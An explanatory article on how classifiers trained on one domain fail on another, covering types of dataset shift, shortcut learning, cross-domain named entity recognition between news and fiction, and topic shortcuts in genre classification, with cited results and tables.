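# Training corpora used outside the domain they represent

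## How a model trained on one kind of data goes wrong on another

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers gather a corpus, a collection of texts or images for training or testing, and usually label each item with the answer the model should produce, such as "spam" for an email or "zebra" for a photograph. A model that assigns labels to new items is called a classifier. To train a classifier, a computer searches a very large set of possible rules for one that makes few mistakes on the labelled examples. That rule can rely on any pattern that separates the labels, including one the developers didn't have in mind.

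A domain is a kind of data with its own typical content, style, source and conditions of collection, such as newspaper reports or hospital X-rays of adults. The source domain is where the training corpus comes from, and the target domain is where people will use the model. A domain mismatch is a difference between the two that matters for the task. The source and target often differ because there is no labelled data from the target. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) ask whether a system trained on records of adults could diagnose heart disease in infants. They also describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, whose images differ from those used to train the hospital's software.

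### What an ordinary test assumes

Developers normally test a classifier by splitting the corpus at random, training on one part and counting errors on the rest. This is an in-domain test; an out-of-domain test uses data from another domain. The in-domain test predicts later performance only if the training items and the items the model will later classify are independent draws from the same distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe this assumption as fundamental to most machine learning.

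Where the assumption holds, it buys a real guarantee. Suppose training picks one rule out of H candidates using n examples. Then, as Kouw and Loog set out, with probability at least 1 − δ the rule's true error exceeds its error on those examples by no more than

√[(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, that comes to 2.3 percentage points. More examples shrink it further.

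The proof rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far a sample average is likely to be from the mean of the distribution that produced the sample. The guarantee applies only to that distribution, so it does not hold when the domain changes. Ten million more novels would give a more precise estimate of a model's error on novels, but its error on news would be as uncertain as before. Mathematicians have proved bounds that apply across domains, but these add terms for the distance between the domains and for the error of the best single rule on both together. If even that rule does badly, a classifier trained on the source domain cannot be expected to be approximately right in the target domain.

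### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. Then p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is the share of each label, p(y given x) is the probability of a label once the input is known, and p(x given y) describes what the inputs with a certain label look like. The probability of meeting a particular input with a particular label factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y given x) · p(x) = p(x given y) · p(y).

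*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts the differences between domains by which factor changes.

| | Changes | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x), in the strict definition |

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Kouw and Loog illustrate it with a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square meets mostly people from the crowded centre, who tend to say yes. They would have given the same answer at home, but the sample overrepresents residents of the centre.

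A model can go wrong on a new domain even when the same rule would be correct in both, because training only approximates that rule. The approximation is good where the corpus has many examples and poor where it has few, and many of the target domain's cases may be of the kinds the corpus rarely includes. González and colleagues measured the effect on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They estimated the share of positive reviews in a batch, and their simplest method classified every review and counted the positives. With half the reviews positive in both training and test, the estimate was off by 1.4 percentage points on average when the two product categories came in matching proportions. When they trained on one category alone and tested on the other, it was off by 10.7 points in one of the two directions.

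Under label shift, label frequencies change, but the items within each label look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes flu more common without changing its symptoms. It does change p(y given x), as González and colleagues point out, since the same cough is now more likely to mean flu. But this change results only from flu becoming more common, so anyone who knows the new share of flu cases can correct for it.

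Concept shift means that the same input, or the same feature of it, should get a different label in the target domain. In Kouw and Loog's example, a system predicts "remission" or "complications" for flu patients, and the labellers later start counting more conditions as complications. Unlabelled data from the target domain cannot correct this, because estimating p(y given x) requires inputs observed together with their labels. González and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest shift for any learning system, and think that handling it inevitably requires another phase of learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

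Usage of these terms varies more than the table suggests. Label shift is also known as prior probability shift or target shift, among other names. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses "concept shift" to mean the appearance of classes that were absent from the training data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails when source and target inputs do not fully overlap, because an input that never occurs in the source domain has no p(y given x) there to compare with. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists another pattern, sub-population shift, in which the data mix several groups and only their proportions change. Real domains usually differ in more than one of these ways.

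### Shortcuts

How much a shift in the data hurts a model's performance depends on which features the model came to rely on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training corpus but isn't what the model is meant to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned their positions and nothing useful about their shape.

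At least three rules would have correctly classified the training pictures: use shape, use location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also score well on held-out pictures with the original layout, so results on those pictures could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

The same thing happens with photographs and medical scans. Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so the detector could guess fairly well from the hospital alone.

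Randomly splitting a corpus leaves the same accidental patterns in the training and held-out data. If cows stand on grass in nearly all the training photographs, they do so in nearly all the held-out ones too, and a model that uses the grass will tend to outscore one that ignores it. Developers who keep the model with the best held-out score are then selecting for this shortcut. Collecting more of the same photographs doesn't help much, since they contain the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. They also quote another researcher who called it "the big lie in machine learning" to assume that training and future data share a distribution.

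### From novels to news: an invented example

In this example with invented figures, developers use excerpts from novels to train a classifier to find texts about crime, then run it on news articles. In both domains, 20% of the texts are about crime. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier checks only whether a text contains "inspector" and whether it contains "court".

| Share of texts containing the word | Novels, crime | Novels, other | News, crime | News, other |
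|---|---|---|---|---|
| "inspector" | 30% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| "court" | 5% | 10% | 40% | 8% |

In the novels, inspectors are detectives and courts are mostly royal. In the news, inspectors mostly check buildings, and courts try people.

Suppose the model has learned the novels' frequencies exactly and treats the two words as independent within each class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a text is about crime. Take a text with "court" and no "inspector". Among novels, crime texts of this sort make up 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.0070 of the total, and other texts of this sort 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.0784. The model's answer is therefore

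0.0070 / (0.0070 + 0.0784) ≈ 8%.

For a news article, the calculation should use the news frequencies. These give 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.97 = 0.0776 for crime and 0.80 × 0.08 × 0.97 = 0.0621 for the rest, so crime makes up 56% of the total.

When "inspector" appears alone, the error is in the opposite direction. The frequencies from the novels give 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.0570 against 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0144, so the model's estimate is 80%. The news frequencies give 0.0036 against 0.0221, so the correct estimate is 14%.

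| Words in the article | Share of news articles | Model's probability of crime | Right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "court" only | 14.0% | 8% | 56% |
| "inspector" only | 2.6% | 80% | 14% |
| both | 0.4% | 65% | 56% |
| neither | 83.0% | 16% | 14% |

If the model flags every text it puts above 50%, its rule amounts to "inspector means crime". "Court" never changes its decision.

The rule flags 60 of the 200 novel excerpts about crime and 16 of the 800 about other subjects. Among news articles, it flags 6 of the 200 about crime and 24 of the other 800. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that have the property, recall is the share of items with the property that the model flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The false positive rate is the share of items without the property that the model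 flags. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive item above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Novels | News |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Precision | 79% | 20% |
| Recall | 30% | 3% |
| F1 | 43% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 3% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.35 |

The classifier no longer works on news, though its accuracy drops by only about six points, which could be mistaken for news being slightly harder to classify. It finds 3% of the crime articles, and its precision of 20% is no better than flagging articles at random, since "inspector" is unrelated to crime in the news. The AUROC is worse than chance because the model gives its lowest scores to articles with "court" alone, which are the most likely to be about crime.

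This is hard to see from accuracy because four texts in five are not about crime. A program that always answers "not crime" scores 80% in both domains, which is higher than the novel-trained model's score on news. Kouw and Loog make the same point about breast-cancer screening, where a classifier that always predicts "healthy" would have a low error but miss every case of cancer.

The held-out test would also have steered the developers wrong if they had been choosing between models. Compare the "inspector" rule with a rule that flags every text containing "court". On novels the "court" rule scores 73.0%, far behind 84.4%. On news it scores 81.6%, ahead of 78.2%, and it finds 40% of the crime articles. Anyone who picked by performance on held-out novels would have thrown away the better model for the job. (Even so, "court" is a shortcut too, and would misfire on tennis reports.)

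This is concept shift in a broad sense of the term. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) restates a widely used taxonomy in which concept shift also covers domains with the same p(y) and a different p(x given y). Here, crime makes up 20% of both domains, but the word frequencies within each class differ. The strict definition of concept shift doesn't fit, because p(x) has changed too. The word "court" occurs in 9% of the novel excerpts and 14% of the articles. Label shift doesn't fit either, because it would require the share of crime to change while the word frequencies within each class stayed the same. If the share had fallen from 20% to 5% in that way, the right answer for "inspector" alone would have fallen from 80% to 45%, and the new share would have been enough to correct the model.

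Whether two domains differ only by covariate shift depends on how much of the text the model sees. Someone who read each text in full would label it the same way whether it came from a novel or a newspaper, so for that reader the domains differ only by covariate shift. But for a model that sees only two words, the right answer for the same input differs between the domains. Tasche proves more generally that when a model sees a reduced version of the input, covariate shift carries over reliably only if the reduced version keeps everything in the full one that bears on the label. Two words from an article keep far too little. Label shift, by contrast, carries over under any such reduction.

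### How risk catalogues name the problem

Several catalogues of AI risks include domain mismatch, under different headings. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, come closest to the account above. They list "Similarity of training and validation data distribution to deployment distribution" among the factors that affect how risky training and validation data are. They write that the danger arises when no data exist for a niche setting and developers use an approximation instead. Their example is a self-driving car trained on Swedish data and sold in Australia, where it encounters kangaroos for the first time. They also write that accuracy on held-out data assumes identical training and deployment distributions, an assumption that often fails in real use.

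*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, divides the problem into hazards that arise at different stages of a system's life. "Insufficient data representation" arises during data collection, when the training data does not match what the system will meet in operation, including rare cases. "Operational data issues" appear at deployment, when the test set turns out to have represented real inputs poorly. Later, during use, the inputs may change (data drift), or their relation to the output may change (concept drift).

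*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's catalogue, which lists training data "not aligned with model's purpose" under "Data contamination". The name can mislead, because many researchers use "contamination" only for test material that has leaked into the training set, which the entry also covers. The novels in the invented example were uncontaminated and a sound corpus for finding crime in novels, but they became the wrong corpus when somebody used the model on a newspaper. The Atlas also has entries for "Improper usage", which is using a model for a purpose its makers did not design it for, and "Unrepresentative risk testing", which is testing on inputs that don't match those expected in deployment. A developer who checked the crime classifier on held-out novels and shipped it to a newsroom would face all three risks.

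## Novels and newspapers: finding names in text

Researchers have used models trained on newspapers to process novels, and vice versa. Much of this work concerns named entity recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organisations named in a text. In "Elizabeth left Longbourn for London", a system should mark "Elizabeth" as a person and "Longbourn" and "London" as places. Historians use such systems to trace a public figure through decades of newspapers, and literary scholars use them to chart which characters in a novel appear together.

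Researchers usually count an entity as found only if the system marks exactly the right words and gives them the right type. They then compute F1 either by pooling all the entities (micro-F1), which lets the most common type dominate the score, or by averaging the scores for each type (macro-F1), which gives rare types as much weight as common ones.

The standard training corpora for finding names in text consist mainly of news and web text. Amalvy, Labatut and Dufour (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Robust Character Detection in Fantasy Novels*, point out that none of the best-known ones contains literature. Fiction differs because novelists invent names, write about people far more than institutions, and often refer to someone without a name, as Jane Austen does with "the elder brother of Isabella's husband" in *Emma*.

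### Chinese web novels and the *People's Daily*

In *A Corpus for Named Entity Recognition in Chinese Novels with Multi-genres*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023) took the first ten chapters of 260 novels from Qidian, a Chinese web-fiction site. The novels cover 13 genres, from martial arts to science fiction, and seven annotators marked 263,135 entities in them. For news, the researchers used the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, from January to June 1998, with 323,368 marked entities. They trained the same model on each corpus. It combines BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, with further layers that turn BERT's output into entity labels. They tested each version on both corpora and reported F1 scores in percent.

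| Trained on | Tested on | Persons | Places | Organisations | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | Novels | 87.72 | 85.41 | 79.09 | 86.73 | 84.07 |
| Novels | News | 44.05 | 46.45 | 13.44 | 38.64 | 34.65 |
| News | News | 96.20 | 96.90 | 97.99 | 96.74 | 97.03 |
| News | Novels | 49.65 | 23.33 | 0.47 | 42.91 | 24.48 |

The novel-trained model scores 58 points below the news-trained one on the news test and 44 points above it on the novel test. The news-trained model's weakness on novels could not be predicted from its score of 96.74 on held-out news.

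The micro-F1 of 42.91 also makes the news-trained model look better on novels than it is, because three-quarters of the entities in the novels are persons, the type it handles least badly. Organisations were its best type on news, but it found almost none of them in the novels. The paper gives its recall for organisations as "0.0023%", but recall that low would keep F1 below 0.005%, and the paper reports an F1 of 0.47%. The two figures are consistent only if the recall is a fraction, 0.0023, which is about 0.23%, or one organisation in 430. The model's precision on organisations was close to its precision on the other two types, so it missed them because it rarely used the label.

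Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the many political bodies in the newspaper, which web novels rarely mention. The novels instead have gangs, martial-arts sects and a Royal School of Magic. Organisations are also much rarer in the novels, which mention persons nearly ten times as often. The two counts are much closer in the *People's Daily* corpus. *The Chinese Named Entity Categorization Based on the People's Daily Corpus* (Xia, Yu and Nishino, 2005) reports 48,709 person names and 41,141 organisation names.

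### What counts as a person

Some of the fall may be due less to the text than to differences in how the two corpora define the task. In the novels, the annotators marked "father", "doctor" and "little boy" as persons when the words referred to a particular character. They marked "restaurant" and "training grounds" as places, and words such as "hospital" and "university" as organisations.

The newspaper corpus marks only proper names, which Xia and colleagues list in four classes: persons, places, organisations and other. A model trained on it learns not to mark "doctor", and this is scored as an error when the model is tested on a novel. A model trained on novels will tend to mark "doctor" in a news report, which lowers its precision.

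Shortened names cause another conflict. The newspaper corpus tags shortened personal names as people, but puts all other shortened names under a separate "abbreviation" tag. So 政协, the everyday name of China's national political advisory body, does not count as an organisation, and the single characters for the two countries in the Chinese phrase for "China–US relations" do not count as places. Xia and colleagues counted 24,760 shortened place names and 6,378 shortened organisation names. If Zhao and colleagues kept the tags as they were, a model trained on novels lost points whenever it tagged one of these names as a place or organisation.

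This is concept shift, and it happens between other corpora too. *Beyond Boundaries* (2024) describes a model trained on one standard corpus, OntoNotes, and tested on another, CoNLL-2003. The model labelled many of CoNLL's locations as "geo-political entities", an OntoNotes type that CoNLL lacks, so its recall for locations was low.

Guidelines differ on whether animals count as persons. Zhao and colleagues followed the guidelines of Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), a research programme, with some changes. An earlier version of the Chinese guidelines, from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), excludes "Morris the cat" from persons, while the novel corpus includes an ice silkworm. The definitions in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) count named animals as persons.

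Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much of the 44-point gap comes from labelling rules. They could have done so by removing the common nouns from the novels' labels and scoring the news-trained model again. Without that measurement, the best evidence comes from experiments that change the text but keep the labelling rules the same.

### Changing the text and keeping the rules

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *GenWebNovel*, labelled chapters from 20 fantasy and 20 historical Chinese web novels under a single set of rules. On historical novels, a model trained on fantasy reached a micro-F1 of 52.24, against 65.20 for one trained on historical novels. On fantasy novels, the history-trained model reached 50.19, against 70.85 for the fantasy-trained one.

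Organisations again had the largest drop. On the historical novels, F1 for organisations was 58.18 after training on history and 7.66 after training on fantasy. A change of text alone can therefore remove most of the score for organisations, so the 0.47 in the newspaper experiment could occur without differences in labelling. The overall losses of 13 and 21 points are much smaller than the 44 in that experiment, though. Labelling rules may account for some of the gap, but so may the text, because a newspaper differs from a novel more than two genres of web fiction differ from each other.

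Unfamiliar names probably account for much of the drop in performance across domains. In the 2023 experiment, the novel-trained model had a micro-F1 of 91.02 on entities that also occurred in its training novels, and 45.07 on those that did not. Both scores are for held-out text from the same novels corpus, labeled by the same rules, and the lower one is close to the cross-domain scores. A model that meets mostly new names might do about that badly even if every corpus used the same labeling rules.

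Models that find names can lose accuracy even between sections of the same newspaper. Agarwal and Nenkova (2023), in *Named Entity Recognition in a Very Homogeneous Domain*, labelled sentences from nine groups of *New York Times* sections under one set of rules. Models averaged 94.9 F1 when tested on the group they were trained on and 86.4 when tested on other groups. The lowest score, 64.2, came from a model trained on classified notices and tested on foreign news. Many of the classifieds were death notices that open with a surname in capitals, and the group also had the smallest training set. Adding ten sentences from each of the other eight groups raised this model's average across all nine from 76.6 to 84.4.

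The clearest comparison of news with literature is in English. Bamman, Popat and Shen (2019), in *An Annotated Dataset of Literary Entities*, introduced LitBank, a corpus of roughly the first 2,000 words of each of 100 works of fiction published before 1923. They labelled it by the rules of ACE 2005, a corpus drawn mainly from news. Both corpora therefore label phrases such as "the boy", and both allow one entity inside another, so that "the cook's sister" contains two persons. The researchers made one notable change: they counted animals and other non-human characters as persons if they speak or think.

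| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | News | 75.3 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| News | Literature | 57.8 | 37.7 | 45.7 |
| Literature | Literature | 75.1 | 62.6 | 68.3 |

Scores still fell 23 points from news to literature when the labelling rules were almost identical, which shows that a change of text alone can lower scores considerably. The difference between this drop and the 44-point drop in Chinese can't be attributed to labelling alone, because the language, the model and the scoring also differ.

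The mix of entities accounts for part of the difference. In LitBank, 67% of entities are people, 15% are facilities such as houses and rooms, and under 1% are organisations. In ACE, organisations and geo-political entities such as countries and cities make up a far larger share. The people and places in Victorian fiction also look different from those in broadcast news, so the difference is not purely label shift.

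A small amount of labelled fiction fixed the problem. The literature-trained model learned from samples of 80 books and did about as well on fiction as the news-trained model did on news. It scored about 20 points higher than the news-trained model for both persons and facilities.

### Women missing from the results

Bamman and colleagues also ran both models over 1,000 other books and looked for phrases that the literature-trained model marked as persons much more often than the news-trained one did. "Mrs.", "Miss", "Lady" and "Aunt" headed the list. The ACE corpus contains 47 instances of "Mr.", three of "Ms.", and none of "Mrs." or of "Miss" as a title.

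To see what this did to the results, they recorded the gender of all 969 people in the test books and computed recall separately for women and men. They then repeated the calculation, excluding mentions that began with "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Miss".

| Trained on | Women found | Men found | Women found, titles excluded | Men found, titles excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 38.0% | 49.6% | 40.4% | 48.3% |
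| Literature | 69.3% | 68.2% | 63.7% | 67.1% |

The news-trained model missed more than half of the men and more than 60% of the women, a gap of 11.6 points. If gender made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The missing titles explain only part of the gap, since 7.9 points remain when they are excluded.

The second gap is less certain, with about a 3.6% probability of arising by chance. Some of it may also come from the books themselves. With titles excluded, the literature-trained model also finds 3.4 points fewer women than men, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

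An overall F1 score does not show any of this. A scholar who used the news-trained model to count characters would underestimate how many are women, and might mistake the result for a fact about Victorian fiction.

### Emma, Gandalf and the form of a name

Standard systems can mislabel even ordinary first names. In *Protagonists' Tagger in Literary Domain*, Łajewska and Wróblewska (2021) tested a ready-made model from spaCy, an open-source language toolkit, on classic novels. It labelled the heroine of *Emma* as an organisation, and Dorian, in *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, as a nationality or a religious or political group. The researchers attribute such errors to the models' training data, which comes from news, blogs and online comments.

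They trained the model further on 485 sentences containing names it had missed and 1,600 sentences from novels into which they had inserted common English names. On three novels not used in this training, recall for persons rose from 79% to 95%, while precision fell from 78% to 69%. The 79% may overstate the original model's recall, because every test sentence contained at least one person the software had already recognised.

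Fantasy names are harder still. Amalvy and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dekker and others, in which existing systems often missed names that are also ordinary words, such as Mercy, and names with apostrophes, such as Rand al'Thor. When the researchers replaced these with regular names, detection improved, although the surrounding sentences stayed the same. The systems had relied on what a name looks like, a shortcut that works on news. Similarly, the Chinese models built on BERT labelled a character called Gu He as a place. The second half of his name means "river", a common ending for place names.

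Amalvy and colleagues tried to improve name recognition in novels without training on labelled novels. They took CoNLL-2003, a corpus of news articles, and changed its treatment of titles to match their fantasy test set. They then added copies of the news sentences with the people renamed after characters from the *Elder Scrolls* video games. After training on this data, BERT recognised more of the unusual names, including Gandalf, Bilbo and Frodo.

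The repair also made the model label too many names as persons. It labelled Elantris, a city, as a person in a sentence where a man's "eyes fell on Elantris". Of 93 new false alarms that the researchers checked, 58 were like this one, where the sentence alone doesn't show whether the name belongs to a person. Precision recovered considerably when they also gave the model the neighbouring sentences. They consider the extra false alarms worth accepting when the goal is to find characters, because filtering out a false alarm afterwards is easier than recovering a character the system missed.

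### Large language models on fiction and historical text

A large language model can attempt the task without training on labelled sentences. The user describes the task in a prompt, possibly with a few worked examples. The model then doesn't learn how to label names directly from the news corpus, but it still has to infer which labelling rules the test uses.

On GenWebNovel, Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT reached an F1 of only 21.90 without examples. Its precision was 68% and its recall 13%, so most of what it marked was right, but it missed most of what the annotators had marked. With three examples, its F1 rose to 51.24. Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, reached 73.74 after the researchers fine-tuned it on other novels in the corpus. Some of ChatGPT's errors were matters of convention. In one sentence, it marked "adult male" where the annotators had marked "a robust adult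 male", and it received no credit.

Performance on historical documents also depends on examples. Zhang and Colavizza (2025), in *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 13 datasets in five languages, mostly newspapers and scholarly commentaries from the 18th to the 20th century. Average F1 was 43.4 with no example and between 55 and 56 with one, and more examples did not improve it.

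The gains were very uneven. On German commentaries, a single randomly chosen example raised F1 from 24.1 to 67.1, while on one set of German newspapers it rose only from 36.7 to 38.6. The commentaries use unusual labels, including one for literary works and another for references such as "Vol. IV", so the example probably helped mainly by showing the model what the annotators wanted. Models trained on labelled data from these collections still did better on all but one of the datasets, which Zhang and Colavizza attribute partly to those models having learned the annotation conventions.

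Results from 2026 are mixed. *ENEIDE* (2026) tested models on two collections of historical Italian text. GLiNER, a small fine-tuned model, had the highest F1 scores, 78.2 and 87.6, beating language models given no examples. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) studied a related task, identifying relations between entities in fiction. It found that labelled examples helped a small model far more than further pretraining on literary text, which made no practical difference.

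However, a general-purpose model beat fine-tuned ones on micro-F1 when tested on a Sanskrit epic. Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Padārtha*, built a test from the *Mahābhārata* and gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash five examples with each verse. Gemini reached a micro-F1 of 71.14 on five broad types of entity, against 63.83 for the best model fine-tuned on the epic. One of the fine-tuned models had a higher macro-F1 than Gemini, at 58.56 against 55.05.

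Gemini's advantage came from names that were not in the training verses. It found 67.2% of these, while no fine-tuned model found more than 27.2%. It was only slightly ahead on names that were in the training verses. Sarkar and colleagues deliberately chose verses with rare names, and about half of the test mentions were new, which favours a model that doesn't depend on having seen a name in the training set. They acknowledge that Gemini may have read the epic during pretraining, since the text is publicly available.

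The researchers had to change the labels as well as the training data. Category schemes designed for modern news have no good place for Garuḍa, a bird, a deity and the mount of the god Viṣṇu. They took most of their 18 detailed categories from a classical Indian system of philosophy and dropped "organisation" because the modern notion of an institution hardly applies to the epic. Even with rules made for the text, annotators disagreed. When a second Sanskrit scholar labelled 1,000 of the verses, the two annotators' choices of which words to mark matched with an F1 of 81.1.

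## Genre classifiers that learn the topic instead

A text's genre, such as news report, product review or academic article, is its function and form, and its topic is what it is about. A football match can be the topic of a news report, a diary entry or an encyclopedia article. *Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections* (Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić, 2023) describes two uses for programs that recognise genre. A search engine could use them to return only recipes, for example, and developers of language models could use them to find out what kinds of text a huge collection of web pages contains.

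In most training corpora, genre and topic are correlated, so a classifier can use topic as a shortcut. If many of the lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) in a corpus come from sites about storms and taxes, a classifier can learn to recognise FAQs by the terms "hurricane" and "tax advice". *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (Roussinov and Sharoff, 2023) takes this example from earlier work. On other websites, such a classifier would miss an FAQ about gardening and might label a news report about a hurricane as an FAQ.

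*Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (Lepekhin and Sharoff, 2021) lists the words most typical of each genre in an English corpus. Some reflect the genre, such as "shall" in legal texts, but many others reflect only the topics of the texts collected. The list for instructions includes "tap", "device" and "screen", and the one for argumentative texts includes "nations" and "reconciliation".

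Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić recount a 2010 comparison in which the best genre classifiers scored above 85% accuracy on their own corpus and below 40% on others. But genre corpora also differ in their sources and in how they define each genre, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to topic.

### Changing the topic and keeping the genres

To isolate topic, Roussinov and Sharoff needed a large collection of texts whose genre and topic were known. They assigned each text's genre by its source. Reviews came from Amazon, encyclopedic articles from Wikipedia, news from newswires, instructions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, personal writing from blogs, and argument from a collection of partisan articles. For the topics, they trained a topic model on 2.3 million British web pages and settled on 25 topics. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur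 together, then gives every text a score for each topic. They called one topic entertainment because its top words include "music", "film" and "band".

For each topic, the researchers built two training sets with equal numbers of texts from all six genres. The on-topic set contained the texts in each genre that scored highest for that topic, and the off-topic set contained those that scored lowest. They trained a classifier on each set and tested both on the same 300 other on-topic texts per genre. For example, a classifier might learn from reviews, news and blogs that have nothing to do with entertainment, and then have to sort entertainment texts by genre. The researchers also removed numbers and punctuation and used a random stretch of 1,000 characters from each text, to keep the models from relying on superficial differences between the sources.

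They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over the 25 topics. The last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

| Training texts per genre | Model | On-topic training | Off-topic training | Off-topic plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | RoBERTa | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| 30 | BERT | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| 100 | RoBERTa | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
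| 100 | BERT | 84.9 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | RoBERTa | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| 1,000 | BERT | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

Roussinov and Sharoff describe the fall as about 20 points with 1,000 training texts per genre and about 30 with fewer. The average falls in their table are slightly smaller, at 16 points with 1,000 texts and 25 to 30 with fewer.

More off-topic data helped, but a few on-topic texts worked about as well or better. RoBERTa did about as well with 30 on-topic texts per genre as with 1,000 off-topic ones, and BERT did 11 points better with the 30. The loss also varied widely by topic. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa lost 2 points on geography and 34 on software.

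Inflated on-topic scores may explain some of the fall. Each genre came from a single source, so a model could learn what Amazon customers say about sports equipment and how newswires report matches. It could then classify sports texts well without learning much about reviews or news in general. RoBERTa's best on-topic average, 94.9, is higher than the 93% that human raters reached on a sample of the texts. A developer with no on-topic data would still get the off-topic score, whatever the reason for the gap.

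Other evidence suggests that genre classifiers don't depend on just a few topical words. Lepekhin and Sharoff took a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, and replaced all the words typical of a text's genre with words typical of other genres. This fooled the classifier on only 15.5% of the English texts and 10.0% of the Russian ones, less often than they expected. The classifier may still have used topic, though, because a topic affects far more of a text's vocabulary than a short list of keywords.

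Replacing the words that mattered most to the classifier with similar ones made it misclassify about a third of the English texts and half of the Russian ones. In one case, just changing "this charity" to "that charity" switched the predicted genre of an appeal for members from promotion to argument. That change doesn't affect the topic, so these classifiers also use unreliable features other than topic.

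### Adding texts on the missing topic

Roussinov and Sharoff tried to repair the off-topic training sets with machine-written texts. For each genre, they fine-tuned a separate copy of T5, a language model that generates text, on the same off-topic texts that the classifier had. Each copy learned to write a text of its genre from a list of keywords. The keywords were the ten words in the original with the highest scores on

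score(w, D) = n(w, D) · Σₜ L(D, t) · L(w, t),

where n(w, D) is how often the word w occurs in the document D, L(D, t) is the document's score for topic t, and L(w, t) is the word's score for that topic. A word scores highly if it occurs often and belongs to the document's main topics.

The researchers then extracted keywords from on-topic texts, ignoring their genre labels, and used the generators to write new texts from them. Keywords from a review of a reggae album, including "music", "fire" and "album", produced a mock encyclopedia entry about a singer, a question about a release date and a new review, among others. The results were often nonsense. For example, the singer in the encyclopedia entry is described as "the master of wits' composition". The researchers added one such text for every original.

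Adding the synthetic texts raised average F1 by 3 to 6 points, closing between a tenth and a quarter of the gap. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the texts' genre labels or took the keywords from off-topic documents. The classifiers therefore benefited from seeing the missing topic in each genre, not just from having more text.

The averages combine very different results across topics. With 1,000 original texts per genre, RoBERTa's score rose from 62.3 to 79.1 on software and from 65.9 to 79.3 on sport. It fell on 8 of the 25 topics, including business, where it went from 93.8 to 88.5. On six of those eight, the classifier already scored above 84 without synthetic texts, so there was little room for improvement and clumsy synthetic texts could do harm.

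Roussinov and Sharoff suggest another reason for the failures. When a topic is closely tied to one genre in the corpus, as law is to news, the generators write poor texts on that topic in other genres. Their scores for law only partly support this. With 30 texts per genre, the synthetic texts lowered the score from 51.3 to 47.0, but with 1,000 they raised it from 75.2 to 83.2.

Another fix is to combine corpora, since an accidental link between topic and genre in one may be absent from the others. Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić merged about 1,000 texts from each of three genre corpora and used them to train a classifier called X-GENRE. The model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *X-GENRE classifier*, compares the model's micro-F1 scores, in percent, with those of classifiers trained on each corpus alone.

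| Trained on | Held-out texts from the same corpus | New English web texts |
|---|---|---|
| FTD (English) | 84.3 | 57.4 |
| CORE (English) | 77.8 | 48.5 |
| GINCO (Slovenian) | 75.4 | 63.2 |
| All three merged | 79.7 | 68.8 |

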